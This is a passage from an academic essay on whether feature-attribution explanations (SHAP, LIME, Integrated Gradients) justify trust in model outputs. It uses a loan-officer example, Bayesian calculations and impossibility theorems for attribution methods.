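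Another problem with the translation argument is that people can test the model. Someone who knows no German can still try out a phrase on German speakers and watch how they respond. Similarly, the outside committee could send the real committee thousands of applications that differed in a single detail and record which it accepted. Peters lists several checks of this kind. Developers can mask the highlighted features and see whether the output changes, alter one feature at a time, add noise to the input, or compare the results of different explanation methods. Such tests provide real evidence for the claim that an output depended on income, even if nobody can read the pattern inside the model.

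Querying answers only part of the objection, however, because the results can be hard to interpret. In the earlier example of income and savings, SHAP gives income a score of 0.5, but if a tester changes income to low, the output falls by the full 1. The score is still correct as an average over orderings. To confirm such a score by queries, the tester would have to try every combination of features, and with 20 features there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. Later work has also proved limits on what attributions of this kind can reveal about a model's behaviour.

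Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since LIME and SHAP are closely related and may make the same mistake. It can also be unclear what a feature stands for. Robbins points out that a model with no access to an applicant's race may learn to use an address, a name or some combination of entries in its place. Querying the model can show that the address matters, but to find out that it is standing in for race, the bank would need information about how the two are connected in the population.

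Robbins is right that nobody can check an attribution against a readable account of the model's reasoning, but people can still test what the attribution implies about the model's behaviour. This takes some effort and careful attention to what the scores mean, and the loan officer usually cannot do it herself. Unless the bank has done the testing for her, she has only the finished list and is in much the same position as the reader who knows no German.

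### Justified belief and justified use

Several of these arguments mix the question of whether a belief is justified with whether it is right to use the system. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart and colleagues, 2020) separates the two. It argues that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so, and that reliabilism cannot supply the moral justification needed in high-stakes uses. It argues that an organisation must surround the model's outputs with robust human processes to provide that justification.

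Either kind of justification can exist without the other. Suppose an applicant's postcode accurately predicts default, partly because it reflects past discrimination. The officer might be justified in believing that the applicant is a bad risk, but the bank would be wrong to refuse him on that ground. A bank might also be right to use a fair and carefully tested model even though the officer knows nothing about the tests and so has no good reason of her own to believe its outputs.

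Buijsman (2026) says explicitly that his argument for explainability is moral and that he does not claim justified belief requires explanations. He reads defenders of accuracy as arguing that a procedure is justified if it leads to the right result often enough, as a criminal trial is meant to do. He replies that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people may reject its correct outputs and accept its wrong ones. He adds that people need to be able to contest decisions and hold someone accountable for them. Because he thinks current explanation methods typically fall short of these aims, he recommends changing the AI's role so that a human can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque model. At the bank, the model might flag entries that deserve a second look, and the officer would then decide from the file and give her own reasons.

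Moral considerations may still affect whether a belief is justified. Schmidt and Blatt argue that how accurate a process must be to count as reliable depends on what is at stake. A model that is right nine times in ten might be reliable enough for deciding which applications to read first, but not for refusing someone a mortgage. If they are right, the officer can settle whether the record justifies her belief only by also considering what would happen to the applicant if the model were wrong.

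## When agreement with what the user already believes is evidence

When the loan officer accepts a refusal because the list names income and debt, she is reasoning roughly that the model relied on what she thinks matters, so its output is probably right. People often judge one another's advice this way. A homeowner who has long suspected her gutters may believe a builder as soon as he blames them for a damp wall. Whether that is a good reason to believe him depends on what he would have said if he were wrong. If he blames the gutters at every house he visits, his diagnosis gives her no evidence about her wall.

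### What the inference needs

Agreement is evidence only if the attribution is faithful. If it is wrong about what the model used, the officer isn't comparing her beliefs with the model's behaviour. Both *EvalAttAI* (2023), a paper on attribution maps for images, and *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that process linked data, caution that an explanation people find sensible may not show what the model used.

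The officer's belief about what predicts default also has to be true. If income has little to do with default among the bank's applicants, a model that relies on income is mistaken, and her agreement shows only that she shares the mistake.

Agreement is evidence for an output only if it is more likely when the output is right than when it is wrong, and a faithful list and a true belief do not guarantee this. Suppose the model uses income and debt, and these are the best predictors of default. Some applicants with low incomes and heavy debts will still repay, perhaps because a relative helps them or they find a better job. The model will wrongly recommend refusing them, and its lists will include income and debt just as they do for applicants who would default. The officer will agree with all these lists and so cannot use them to tell which refusals are mistaken.

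Agreement can also be informative when the attribution is not faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights meaningful words only when the model is right. Agreement is therefore evidence when it occurs at different rates in right and wrong cases. The usual reasons to expect such a difference are that the attributions are faithful and the user's beliefs are true. A user without those reasons would need to have observed the difference directly.

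### How far agreement should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount by which the officer should change her probability that a recommendation is right. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the model's recommendations are right, and that its lists match her views in 90 per cent of the right cases and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 800 are right, and she agrees with the lists for 720 of them. The other 200 are wrong, and she agrees with the lists for 120 of them. She therefore agrees with 840 lists, of which 720, or 86 per cent, accompany right recommendations. Of the 160 lists she disagrees with, half accompany right recommendations. So agreement should raise her probability from 0.80 to 0.86, and disagreement should lower it to 0.50.

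The same calculation is quicker with odds, meaning the probability that the output is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The odds start at 4 to 1. The last fraction is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which makes the new odds 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. Only that fraction depends on the explanation, and different values of it lead to quite different conclusions:

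| Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Probability right after agreement | Probability right after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.73 | 0.94 |

If the officer agrees with 90 per cent of the lists both when the recommendation is right and when it is wrong, she should ignore her agreement, even though she may find every list reassuring.

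If a user is mistaken about which features matter, her agreement with an explanation may count against the output. Suppose she thinks the length of an applicant's credit history matters most. The model ranks credit history first mainly when the rest of the file is nearly empty, and it tends to get those applicants wrong. She would then agree with its feature lists more often when its recommendations are wrong. If she agrees with the list in 60 per cent of right cases and 90 per cent of wrong ones, agreement should lower her probability that a recommendation is right from 0.8 to 0.73.

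Even in the favourable case, agreement raises the officer's probability that a recommendation is right by only six percentage points, whereas disagreement lowers it by thirty. For agreement to raise it from 0.80 to 0.95, the lists would have to look sensible in only about 19 per cent of wrong cases and still look sensible in 90 per cent of right ones. Her probability must average 0.80 over all 1,000 recommendations, so if she grows more confident after each sensible list but explains away each odd one, she will end up too confident in the model overall.

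A loan officer may also often agree with the model's lists for reasons unrelated to whether borrowers default. If the bank trained the model to reproduce past officers' decisions, the model will have learned their priorities, including any mistaken ones. A current officer trained the same way as those officers would often agree with its lists, but her agreement would not independently confirm them, because both reflect the same priorities. Her agreement with a model trained on actual repayments would be more independent.

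Some methods are designed to produce agreement. Mattioli and colleagues describe one, called HINT, that uses people's annotations in training so that the model's explanations resemble the maps people make of the important parts of an image. This may improve the model, but developers would have to test its accuracy to find out. A user who noticed that the explanations matched her expectations would be seeing a match that the training was designed to produce.

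### Why a user needs beliefs of her own

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that attribution methods do not use the true outcome and derive a limit on what a user can learn from an explanation.

They begin with three things a user might want to understand. The task decision boundary is the true relation between inputs and answers, a function $f$. The model decision boundary, $g$, is the relation between inputs and the model's outputs. Model error is the function $z(x)=\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq g(x)]$, which equals 1 where the model's output differs from the true answer and 0 elsewhere. For example, suppose each loan applicant is a point on a chart of income against debt. One line separates the people who would repay from those who would default, and another separates the people the model accepts from those it refuses. The model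 is wrong about everyone who falls between the lines.

A loan officer mainly wants to understand the task boundary, because her job is to tell good risks from bad ones. A rejected applicant may care more about the model's boundary and its errors, since he might want to appeal. Each user has an approximation of these functions, and Chen and colleagues measure the user's understanding by how often the user's answers match the functions' actual outputs.

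Chen and colleagues first prove that an explanation derived from a model can help a user predict the model's output if she cannot see it. In an experiment reported in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), explanations did help people predict an AI's classification when it was wrong, but not when it was right. Chen and colleagues' second theorem covers a user who can already see the output, as the loan officer can. An explanation derived only from the model cannot improve her understanding of the task or of the model's errors beyond what the output itself provides, unless we make assumptions about her intuitions. By intuitions they mean her knowledge or beliefs about this particular task, which may be false.

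They illustrate the theorem with an alien who understands no human language and uses a model that sorts texts by topic. The model labels a text "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the label. But it doesn't know whether texts containing that string are about sports, so the explanation doesn't help it judge whether the label is correct. It can do no better than accept the model's answer every time.

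To see why the theorem holds, imagine two applicants whose files are identical, one of whom will repay while the other will default. The model gives them the same output, and because the attribution method works only from the model and the file, nothing in their lists can reveal which applicant is which. In symbols, with $X$ for the file, $Y$ for the true outcome and $E$ for the explanation,

$$P(Y\mid X,g,E)=P(Y\mid X,g).$$

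Once the file and the model are fixed, the explanation adds no information about the outcome or about model error, which depends only on the outcome and the output. The officer does not know the whole model, so she may well learn something about $g$ from the list. But unless she has some belief that connects what she has learned with default, she cannot use it to judge the outcome, just as the alien cannot use "basketball".

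Chen and colleagues prove that, when people do not already know the answers to a task, a person without intuitions about it cannot use explanations to achieve complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. They also ran an experiment with people, but say it does not directly substantiate the theorems.

The proof assumes that the displayed output is the best the model can offer, which may not be true of every screen. If the bank showed its officers only the word "refuse", an officer could add the SHAP scores, totalling 42 points, to the average of 20 per cent and find that the model's estimate was 62 per cent. She would then know that this refusal was less certain than one based on an estimate of 95 per cent. That would tell her something about the chance of error, but the bank could have given her the same information by displaying the estimate.

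The theorems also cover one case at a time and treat the user's understanding as fixed. If the alien later learned the true topic of each text, it could work out that labels based on "basketball" were usually right. It would then have an intuition about the task that it could not have got from the explanations alone.

A bank could do this learning for the officer. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations include information about the task and the model's errors, for instance that the model is 90 per cent accurate when a certain word is an important feature. The officer's screen might show how often the model had been right about past applicants whose lists had low income at the top. She could then rely on a measurement, rather than a guess, of how strong agreement is as evidence. For refusals, however, the bank would again have few outcomes on which to base this measurement.

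### Why perfect knowledge would not help either

A more general result concerns a user at the opposite extreme from the alien. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal agent who knows exactly how inputs, outputs and explanations go together with the true state of the world, and who always chooses the action with the highest expected benefit. They prove that such an agent never does better on average for having an explanation:

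$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}.$$

Here $R$ is the agent's expected performance with the information in the subscript, $X$ is the features of the case, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction and $Z$ is the explanation. Since $Z$ is calculated from the features and the prediction, it can leave out information that they contain but cannot add any. The prediction is itself calculated from the model's inputs, so the ideal agent would not need it if it already had all of them.

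Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers explanations to help people decide assumes that people do not extract all the information in the features. This is reasonable, since an officer with a 12-page file may overlook a debt, and the list might draw her attention to it.

An explanation therefore cannot help someone who knows nothing about the task, or someone who already makes perfect use of the information. It might help someone who has some true beliefs about lending but cannot use all the information in the file. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant with a low income starts work as a doctor next month, although his form does not mention it. Guo and colleagues allow for features like this that only the person can observe. When the list shows that the applicant's low income accounts for most of the model's estimate, the officer can see that her extra knowledge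 bears on the main ground for refusal. She might not have worked this out without the list, although an ideal agent would have.

They also used chest X-rays and medical records to estimate how much an explanation, without the rest of the case, would help with a hypothetical decision about whether to perform an invasive test. LIME and SHAP explanations carried less information about the disease than examples of similar patients did. Even the most informative kind of explanation fell far short of what the ideal agent could get from the features, so a doctor would still have to find most of the relevant information in the X-ray and the record.

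### Which factors matter and how they matter

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intuition that could connect an explanation with the model's errors. Intuitions about relevance concern which information the model should use. Someone who believes that race should not affect a prediction of reoffending, for instance, may suspect any prediction that relies on it. Intuitions about mechanism concern how the information should affect the answer. If people with more education reoffend less, a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated has used a relevant fact in the wrong direction.

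Explanations differ in which of these intuitions a user can apply. A heat map that only marks the important region of an X-ray lets a doctor apply her intuitions about relevance, but not those about mechanism. The officer's list is more informative because it also shows that low income raises the estimated risk. If it had shown low income lowering the risk, the officer would have had good reason to look again, even though she considers income an important factor.

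The direction of a factor's effect is still only a small part of how the model used it. The same low income might be a serious risk for an applicant with three children and hardly any risk for one who lives rent-free with his parents. A model that didn't account for this difference could add 25 points to both risk estimates. The officer would agree with both lists, since each has the right factor with the right sign, but the model would have overestimated one applicant's risk. The more loosely an explanation describes what the model did, the easier it is for the user to agree with it when the output is wrong.

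### The dilemma about discovery

Chen and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, such as naming the objects in photographs, people already know the answers and want a model to give the same ones. People do not reliably know the answers in a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or telling fake reviews from real ones. A user can check the output of an emulation task herself, so she needs no explanation to decide whether it is right. An explanation could help her in a discovery task, but she is also less likely to know which factors should matter.

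In a collection of hotel reviews that Chen and colleagues discuss, the word "Chicago" was an important sign of a fake. The hotels were in Chicago, and paid writers produced the fake reviews. People inventing a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood, so the name of the city can be a clue. Most readers would consider it irrelevant. Chen and colleagues use the word twice, first as an example of something people would rightly think a model should not rely on, and then as a real clue that could teach people something new. A reader who saw "Chicago" highlighted would react the same way in either case, and could not tell from the highlighting which case she was in.

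Agreement with the user's beliefs is the strongest evidence where she knows the subject well, which is also where she least needs the model. When the model has found something that people do not know, its explanations will tend to conflict with her beliefs, and she will doubt the outputs from which she could have learned most. This is the position of the user in the Bayesian example who agrees with 60 per cent of the lists for right outputs and 90 per cent of those for wrong ones. She should be more confident in an output when she disagrees with its list, but she cannot know this unless somebody has checked the outputs.

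Most experts are arguably in neither position. The loan officer knows that income and debt matter but is not good at combining them, and a model could combine the same factors better. Much professional work is probably like this, which explains why an expert and a useful model may often agree about the factors. But it also makes their agreement less informative. If the model's mistakes come from combining the right factors badly, its explanations will list those factors whether its output is right or wrong.

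Investigating an explanation that disagrees with established views can sometimes lead to a discovery. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes research by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to detect type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Researchers have traditionally concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best-performing model relied mostly on two other kinds of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also drew the team's attention to fat cells, and they then measured how far those cells were from clusters of hormone-producing cells. After allowing for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes. They would have missed this if they had rejected the model just because it disagreed with established views.

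Oh also considers the objection that people read explanations in a way that confirms what they already think. He replies that human experts are prone to the same bias, and that science has developed ways of controlling it without giving up on expert judgement. The diabetes researchers, whom Oh does not mention in this reply, had such a control because they made new measurements that could have shown their interpretation to be wrong. The loan officer makes no such measurements, so if she accepts the lists she agrees with and dismisses the others, nothing in her work will correct her.

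### Knowing what is irrelevant

The best reply to the dilemma is that it is often easier to know which factors are irrelevant than to know the answer. An officer who could not predict default can still be sure that an application's reference number should make no difference. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that a model should not base any decision on the number of commas in a text. She can believe this without knowing how to classify the text, and it lets her recognise some bad outputs even in a discovery task.

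This reply succeeds, but mainly as a defence of using explanations to find reasons for doubt. Suppose, again for illustration, that an obviously irrelevant factor heads the list in 20 per cent of wrong cases and 2 per cent of right ones. If the officer sees such a factor, the probability that the output is right falls from 0.80 to 0.29. If she doesn't, it rises only to 0.83. The officer who accepted the refusal saw no irrelevant factor, so she gained very little additional reason to believe the output was right, even if she is an excellent judge of irrelevance.

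Users can also be wrong to believe that a factor is irrelevant, as "Chicago" shows. Such beliefs are most reliable when the user knows how the factor got into the data. A bank that assigns reference numbers at random can be confident that they are unrelated to default. If it gives each branch its own range of numbers, the numbers may indicate where an applicant lives, which might help to predict default.

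### Trust based on the user's priors

Intrinsic trust, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define it, requires the model's reasoning to agree with the user's priors, meaning her existing views about how the decision should be made. Like Chen and colleagues, they conclude that someone without relevant priors cannot gain this kind of trust. They imagine a lay person looking at a small decision tree for a task that requires expert knowledge. She can follow every branch, but she has no view about whether the tree tests for the right things, so understanding it gives her no reason to trust it.

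The user's prior beliefs need not be detailed. A patient may trust a doctor more because she cites respectable studies, even if he could not follow them himself. He only needs to know that the studies are respectable and support her claims. A new loan officer might rely on an experienced colleague's view of which factors are sound, but the officer's justification would then depend on the colleague being right.

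What agreement supports also depends on what the user is trusting the model to do. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call this the contract, and they argue that anyone who claims people trust a model should state it. "The model's outputs are correct" is one contract, and "the model does not discriminate by race" is another. A list that names only income, debt and credit history may be relevant to both, but agreement that supports one need not support the other. An officer might reasonably take the list as a sign that the model is doing nothing outrageous and still have little reason to think it is right about this applicant.

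The Bayesian example shows that a match with the user's priors is evidence of trustworthiness when it is more common among good models than bad ones, or among right outputs than wrong ones. Suppose the officer does not know whether the bank has installed a carefully built model or a faulty one that relies on reference numbers. A list headed by income is more likely to come from the careful model, so it gives her some reason to think that she is using a good one. If she already knows from tests that her model is right 80 per cent of the time, she has much less to learn about the model as a whole. Her agreement with an explanation must then help her to distinguish that model's right outputs from its wrong ones, which is harder.

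### From the model's factors to the world

Oh and Jin argue that the officer cannot conclude that low income makes people default just because an accurate model relies on it, though the explanation's agreement with her own belief may tempt her to. Even a perfect record and a perfectly faithful explanation would not justify the conclusion, because neither involves checking what causes outcomes in the world. They develop the argument through three cases, each with wider agreement between the model and the world than the last.

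DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers happened to predict the diagnosis because the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients had come from different sources. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations had been faithful throughout, but they presented the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs. A radiologist could have told the two apart from her knowledge of X-rays.

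In the second case, the misleading feature, such as how patients are positioned for the X-ray, predicts the diagnosis in every group of patients that researchers can test. A model that relied on position would make the same predictions as one that relied on signs of disease, so their test results would be identical however many patients the researchers added. The two models would disagree about a patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person. If no such patient turns up, researchers have to separate position from disease themselves, for example by altering an image or finding a ward that positions everyone alike. To do so, they must already know something about how position and disease are connected.

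The third case is a model whose outputs agree with the world on every possible input. Even this model might not work as the world does, because different processes can produce the same results. A digital watch and a pendulum clock may show the same time all day, but someone who opened the watch would not learn how the clock works. Oh and Jin imagine two perfect models, one whose internal structure matches the phenomenon and one whose structure does not. Faithful descriptions of these models would give one scientist a true account of the phenomenon and another a false one. Both scientists would have the same evidence, a perfect record and a faithful explanation, so the first scientist's belief would be true by luck.

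A developer could try to avoid the problem by restricting the model to a structure that matches the real causes. Oh and Jin reply that the developer would then have built knowledge of those causes into the model and could not claim to have discovered it there. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses if existing theory or further tests support them, as the measurements did in the diabetes research.

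The loan officer's own belief about income might supply the causal knowledge that the model and the explanation lack. If it rests on good evidence, such as studies of what happens to borrowers whose pay is cut, she may be justified in thinking that low income causes default, but she would have been justified before she saw the list. If her belief is only a habit of thought, seeing income listed as a factor in an accurate model may persuade her that she has found the cause of default, when she has learned only that income helps the model predict it.

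Oh and Jin accept that people can still rely on predictions. They agree with reliabilists that someone may be justified in believing a model's output is approximately right "with no further account of why". But the officer would need to know about causes if the applicant asked her how to become a better risk.

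## Mathematical limits on what an attribution reveals about a model

A refused applicant may ask the loan officer what would happen if he changed something in his file. To answer, she has to predict how the model would respond. She may try to do this from the attribution scores on her screen, but a small example shows how that can fail.

In the earlier model that outputs 1 only if income and savings are both high, SHAP gave each of them 0.5 for an applicant at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). Now consider a model that outputs the average of the two entries. High income adds 0.5 to its output whether or not savings are high, and high savings add 0.5 whatever the income, so the scores are again 0.5 and 0.5. But the two models respond differently if the applicant spends his savings:

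| Model | Score for income | Score for savings | Output at (1,1) | Output without savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Averages them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A model that approves anyone with either high income or high savings would also get scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but its output would stay at 1 if only savings fell. The same scores are therefore compatible with savings being essential, being worth half the output, or making no difference once income is high. Integrated Gradients cannot distinguish the models either. If we write them as $x_1x_2$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which give the right outputs when the inputs are zeros and ones, the method assigns 0.5 to each feature in all three.

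These scores are all correct, since different effects can have the same average over orderings. The officer would be right to believe that income and savings have equal Shapley values, but she would be guessing if she told the applicant that he would keep half his score without savings.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem arises with continuous features as well as when everything is coded as 0 or 1, and that it affects a wide range of questions about what a model would do.

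Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline cases. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would have if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients when the model is smooth enough. LIME and the plain gradient do not.

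Together, the two properties determine every score in a model of this additive kind:

$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}_{X_j\sim\mu_j}f_j(X_j).$$

Income's score thus depends on its contribution at the applicant's own income and its average contribution over the baseline. Whether the contribution rises or falls just above his income does not enter the formula.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. She wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a little, by at most $\delta$, while the others stayed the same. She has two hypotheses, for instance that the estimated risk would fall as income rose and that it would rise. She looks at the scores and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis in favour of the second. Her rule $h$ gives the probability that she rejects it, so she may toss a coin if she likes. Two numbers measure how good the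 rule is. Its specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis:

$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(0)}}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(1)}}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

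The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value, $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ for the models that fit the first hypothesis and $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ for those that fit the second. A user who ignores the scores and always rejects with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

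$$\mathrm{Spec}\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}.$$

So no rule has a better guarantee than one that ignores the scores.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes cases outside the small interval. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the interval can be enough. Second, the class of possible models includes models that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can meet this condition, because a common type computes functions made of such pieces.

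The proof works by building models that behave differently but in which a feature gets the same score. For example, the officer's applicant has an estimated risk of 62 per cent, and his low income adds 25 points. In a simple case, he earns £30,000, the baseline is a single past applicant who earned £50,000, and income affects the estimate independently of the other entries. Income's score is then his estimate at £30,000 minus his estimate at £50,000. Income will score 25 points in any model that estimates his risk at 62 per cent at the lower income and 37 per cent at the higher one, whatever the model estimates for incomes in between.

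| Effect of each extra £1,000 between £25,000 and £35,000 | Estimate at £30,000 | Estimate at £32,000 | Estimate at £50,000 | Income's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers risk by 1 point | 62 | 60 | 37 | 25 |
| No effect | 62 | 62 | 37 | 25 |
| Raises risk by 1 point | 62 | 64 | 37 | 25 |

Each model needs only a straight line from its value at £35,000 down to 37 at £50,000. The general proof uses the same construction for any baseline, fixing the model's behaviour near the applicant and changing the slope of a line outside the interval to give the score any chosen value. Two models for which the user's question has opposite answers can therefore have the same scores, and a rule that uses only the scores has to treat them alike. If the rule rejects the first hypothesis with probability $q$ for one model, it does so for the other, so its specificity is at most $1-q$ and its sensitivity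 at most $q$.

### Two inferences the theorem rules out

People often infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output. An officer who sees that existing debt adds 12 points to an applicant's estimate might advise him to pay some of it off. The theorem shows that doing so might not lower the estimate, and could even raise it.

A score of zero also does not establish that a feature makes no difference, although people infer this. Suppose the estimate falls from 62 at an income of £30,000 to 57 at £35,000, then rises back to 62 at £50,000. Income's score is zero, yet a small pay rise would lower the applicant's estimate. Bilodeau and colleagues give the real example of Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain rules had no effect on the measure of survival. That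 conclusion may be right, but the values alone could not establish it.

A feature can have a SHAP score of zero at every data point even though the model depends on it. Researchers who use SHAP in the sciences often average the size of each feature's scores over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages, so they could discard a feature the model uses. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give an example where the data points lie on a ring and the function clearly depends on both coordinates, but the first coordinate's SHAP score is exactly zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because SHAP combines feature values from different cases, such as one applicant's income and another's debt. Some of these combinations fall off the ring, where there are no data, and the function's values there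 can cancel out the coordinate's effect.

They also proved when the inference is sound. The bank must check income's score at every combination of values the separate features can take, including combinations that no applicant has. If the score is zero at all of them, the model's output does not depend on income at any of them, and the bank can safely drop it. A similar guarantee holds when the average score is small but not zero, provided the bank also computes the scores from such combinations. In practice, it only needs to shuffle each column of its data separately before running SHAP. The inference then holds for someone examining the whole model, but the officer, who has only one applicant's list, still cannot conclude from a zero that the feature is irrelevant to that applicant.

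### Tests on eight datasets

Ordinary training might seldom produce models like those in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each. The classifiers had average accuracies between 80 and 100 per cent. For 20 test cases per dataset, the team computed attributions and compared them with the network's outputs when one feature changed. To get these outputs, they made 20 copies of each case, moved the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy.

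They tested whether attributions could show two things. The first was whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, which matters to a person seeking a different decision. The second was whether the output was more sensitive to the feature than it was for 80 per cent of comparison cases, which matters for detecting reliance on something like a watermark. For each test, they tried 40 thresholds for the attribution score and plotted how many detections were correct and how many were false.

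SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing. The results were similar for movements of anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent of the feature's range.

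Some of these failures come from the simple way the tests read the scores. The team predicted the direction of an effect by checking whether the score was above a threshold. But suppose a model lowers the risk by one point for every extra £1,000 of income, at all incomes. An applicant who earns less than average gets a positive score for income, although a higher income would reduce his risk. A reader could correct for this by comparing the applicant's income with the baseline, which here is the average. Similarly, a feature close to its average gets a small score however steeply the output depends on it. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's lowest value instead of its average, which fits this explanation because no case can then fall below the baseline.

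The theorem covers every rule for reading the scores, but only in the worst case. The experiments use networks that people might really train and test only a simple rule. Many users probably read scores by that rule, so the experiments still give them reason to doubt what they infer from the scores.

### Whether a worst case matters in ordinary cases

A rule for interpreting attribution scores could be correct for 99% of the models that banks actually build and still have a guaranteed accuracy no better than a coin toss, because the guarantee depends on the worst model. Reliabilists judge a belief by whether it was formed in a way that usually produces true beliefs, so if attributions mostly led people to true beliefs about the models in use, the theorem would not make those beliefs unjustified.

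Bilodeau and colleagues defend their standard as the usual one in statistics, where a test must control its errors for every possibility that a hypothesis allows. This standard is reasonable for anyone who offers a guarantee, such as a bank that tells a regulator its model ignores postcodes, but justified belief requires less. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that infinitely many models are troublesome, but this doesn't show how common such models are, because infinitely many models are well-behaved too.

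One of their results does concern averages. They take the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, draw $a$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the output at $x=1$. They report that the score has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, $x^2-x$ has a slope of 1 at $x=1$, but if the baseline values average zero and their squares average 0.75, its score is $-0.75$. However, the proof of the general figure assumes that the baseline values average zero. With $n=2$ and a single baseline value of 0.8, the signs would disagree for only about 2 per cent of the models. Frequent errors are therefore possible even in very simple models, but this result cannot be used to estimate the error rate on the officer's screen.

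The theorem establishes that her justification has to come partly from something other than the scores. She might know, for example, that the bank has constrained its model so that the estimated risk never rises with income. That rules out the last model in the table of incomes above but leaves the other two, and an extra £2,000 would help under only one of those. If she knows nothing about how the bank built its model, the experiments are her best evidence, and they give her a reason to doubt any conclusion about small changes that she draws from SHAP.

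Her list is more useful for working out what would happen if an entry were replaced with its baseline value. In the simplified example, a score of 25 for income correctly implies that the same applicant with the baseline income of £50,000 would have an estimate 25 points lower. That is a large change in income, and the conclusion depends on income acting independently of the other entries. In the model that requires both income and savings, the same inference is wrong even when income changes all the way to the baseline.

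### Models for which attributions are informative

If the model is linear, dividing a feature's SHAP score by the feature's distance from its baseline average gives the coefficient, which is enough to calculate how any change to that feature would affect the output. If the model is additive, one score gives only one point on the feature's curve, but the bank could trace the whole curve by computing scores at many incomes. At £32,000, the three models in the table would give income scores of 23, 25 and 27, so a second list computed at that income would distinguish models that the first could not.

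Even a correct coefficient may mislead someone who wants to know what predicts default. Suppose steady pay predicts default and bonuses are random and unrelated to default, but the application form records only total income and the bonus. A good linear model subtracts the bonus from the total to recover steady pay. The bonus therefore gets a non-zero coefficient, and a large bonus appears on the list as raising the applicant's risk. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports proofs by Kindermans, Wilming and their colleagues that many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, give importance to suppressors. The attribution is faithful here, since the model does use the bonus, but an officer who knew that bonuses have nothing to do with default might reject a sound calculation because of the attribution.

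For complicated models, the plain gradient has an advantage over SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change in the feature is small enough. Complete and linear methods have no better guarantee than guessing on the same task, because their scores depend on what the model does at a distant baseline. But to rely on the gradient, the user has to know what counts as small enough. In the last row of the table of incomes, the gradient at £30,000 is one point per £1,000. Extrapolating from it gives the correct estimate of 64 at £32,000, but gives 82 at £50,000, where the model's estimate is 37.

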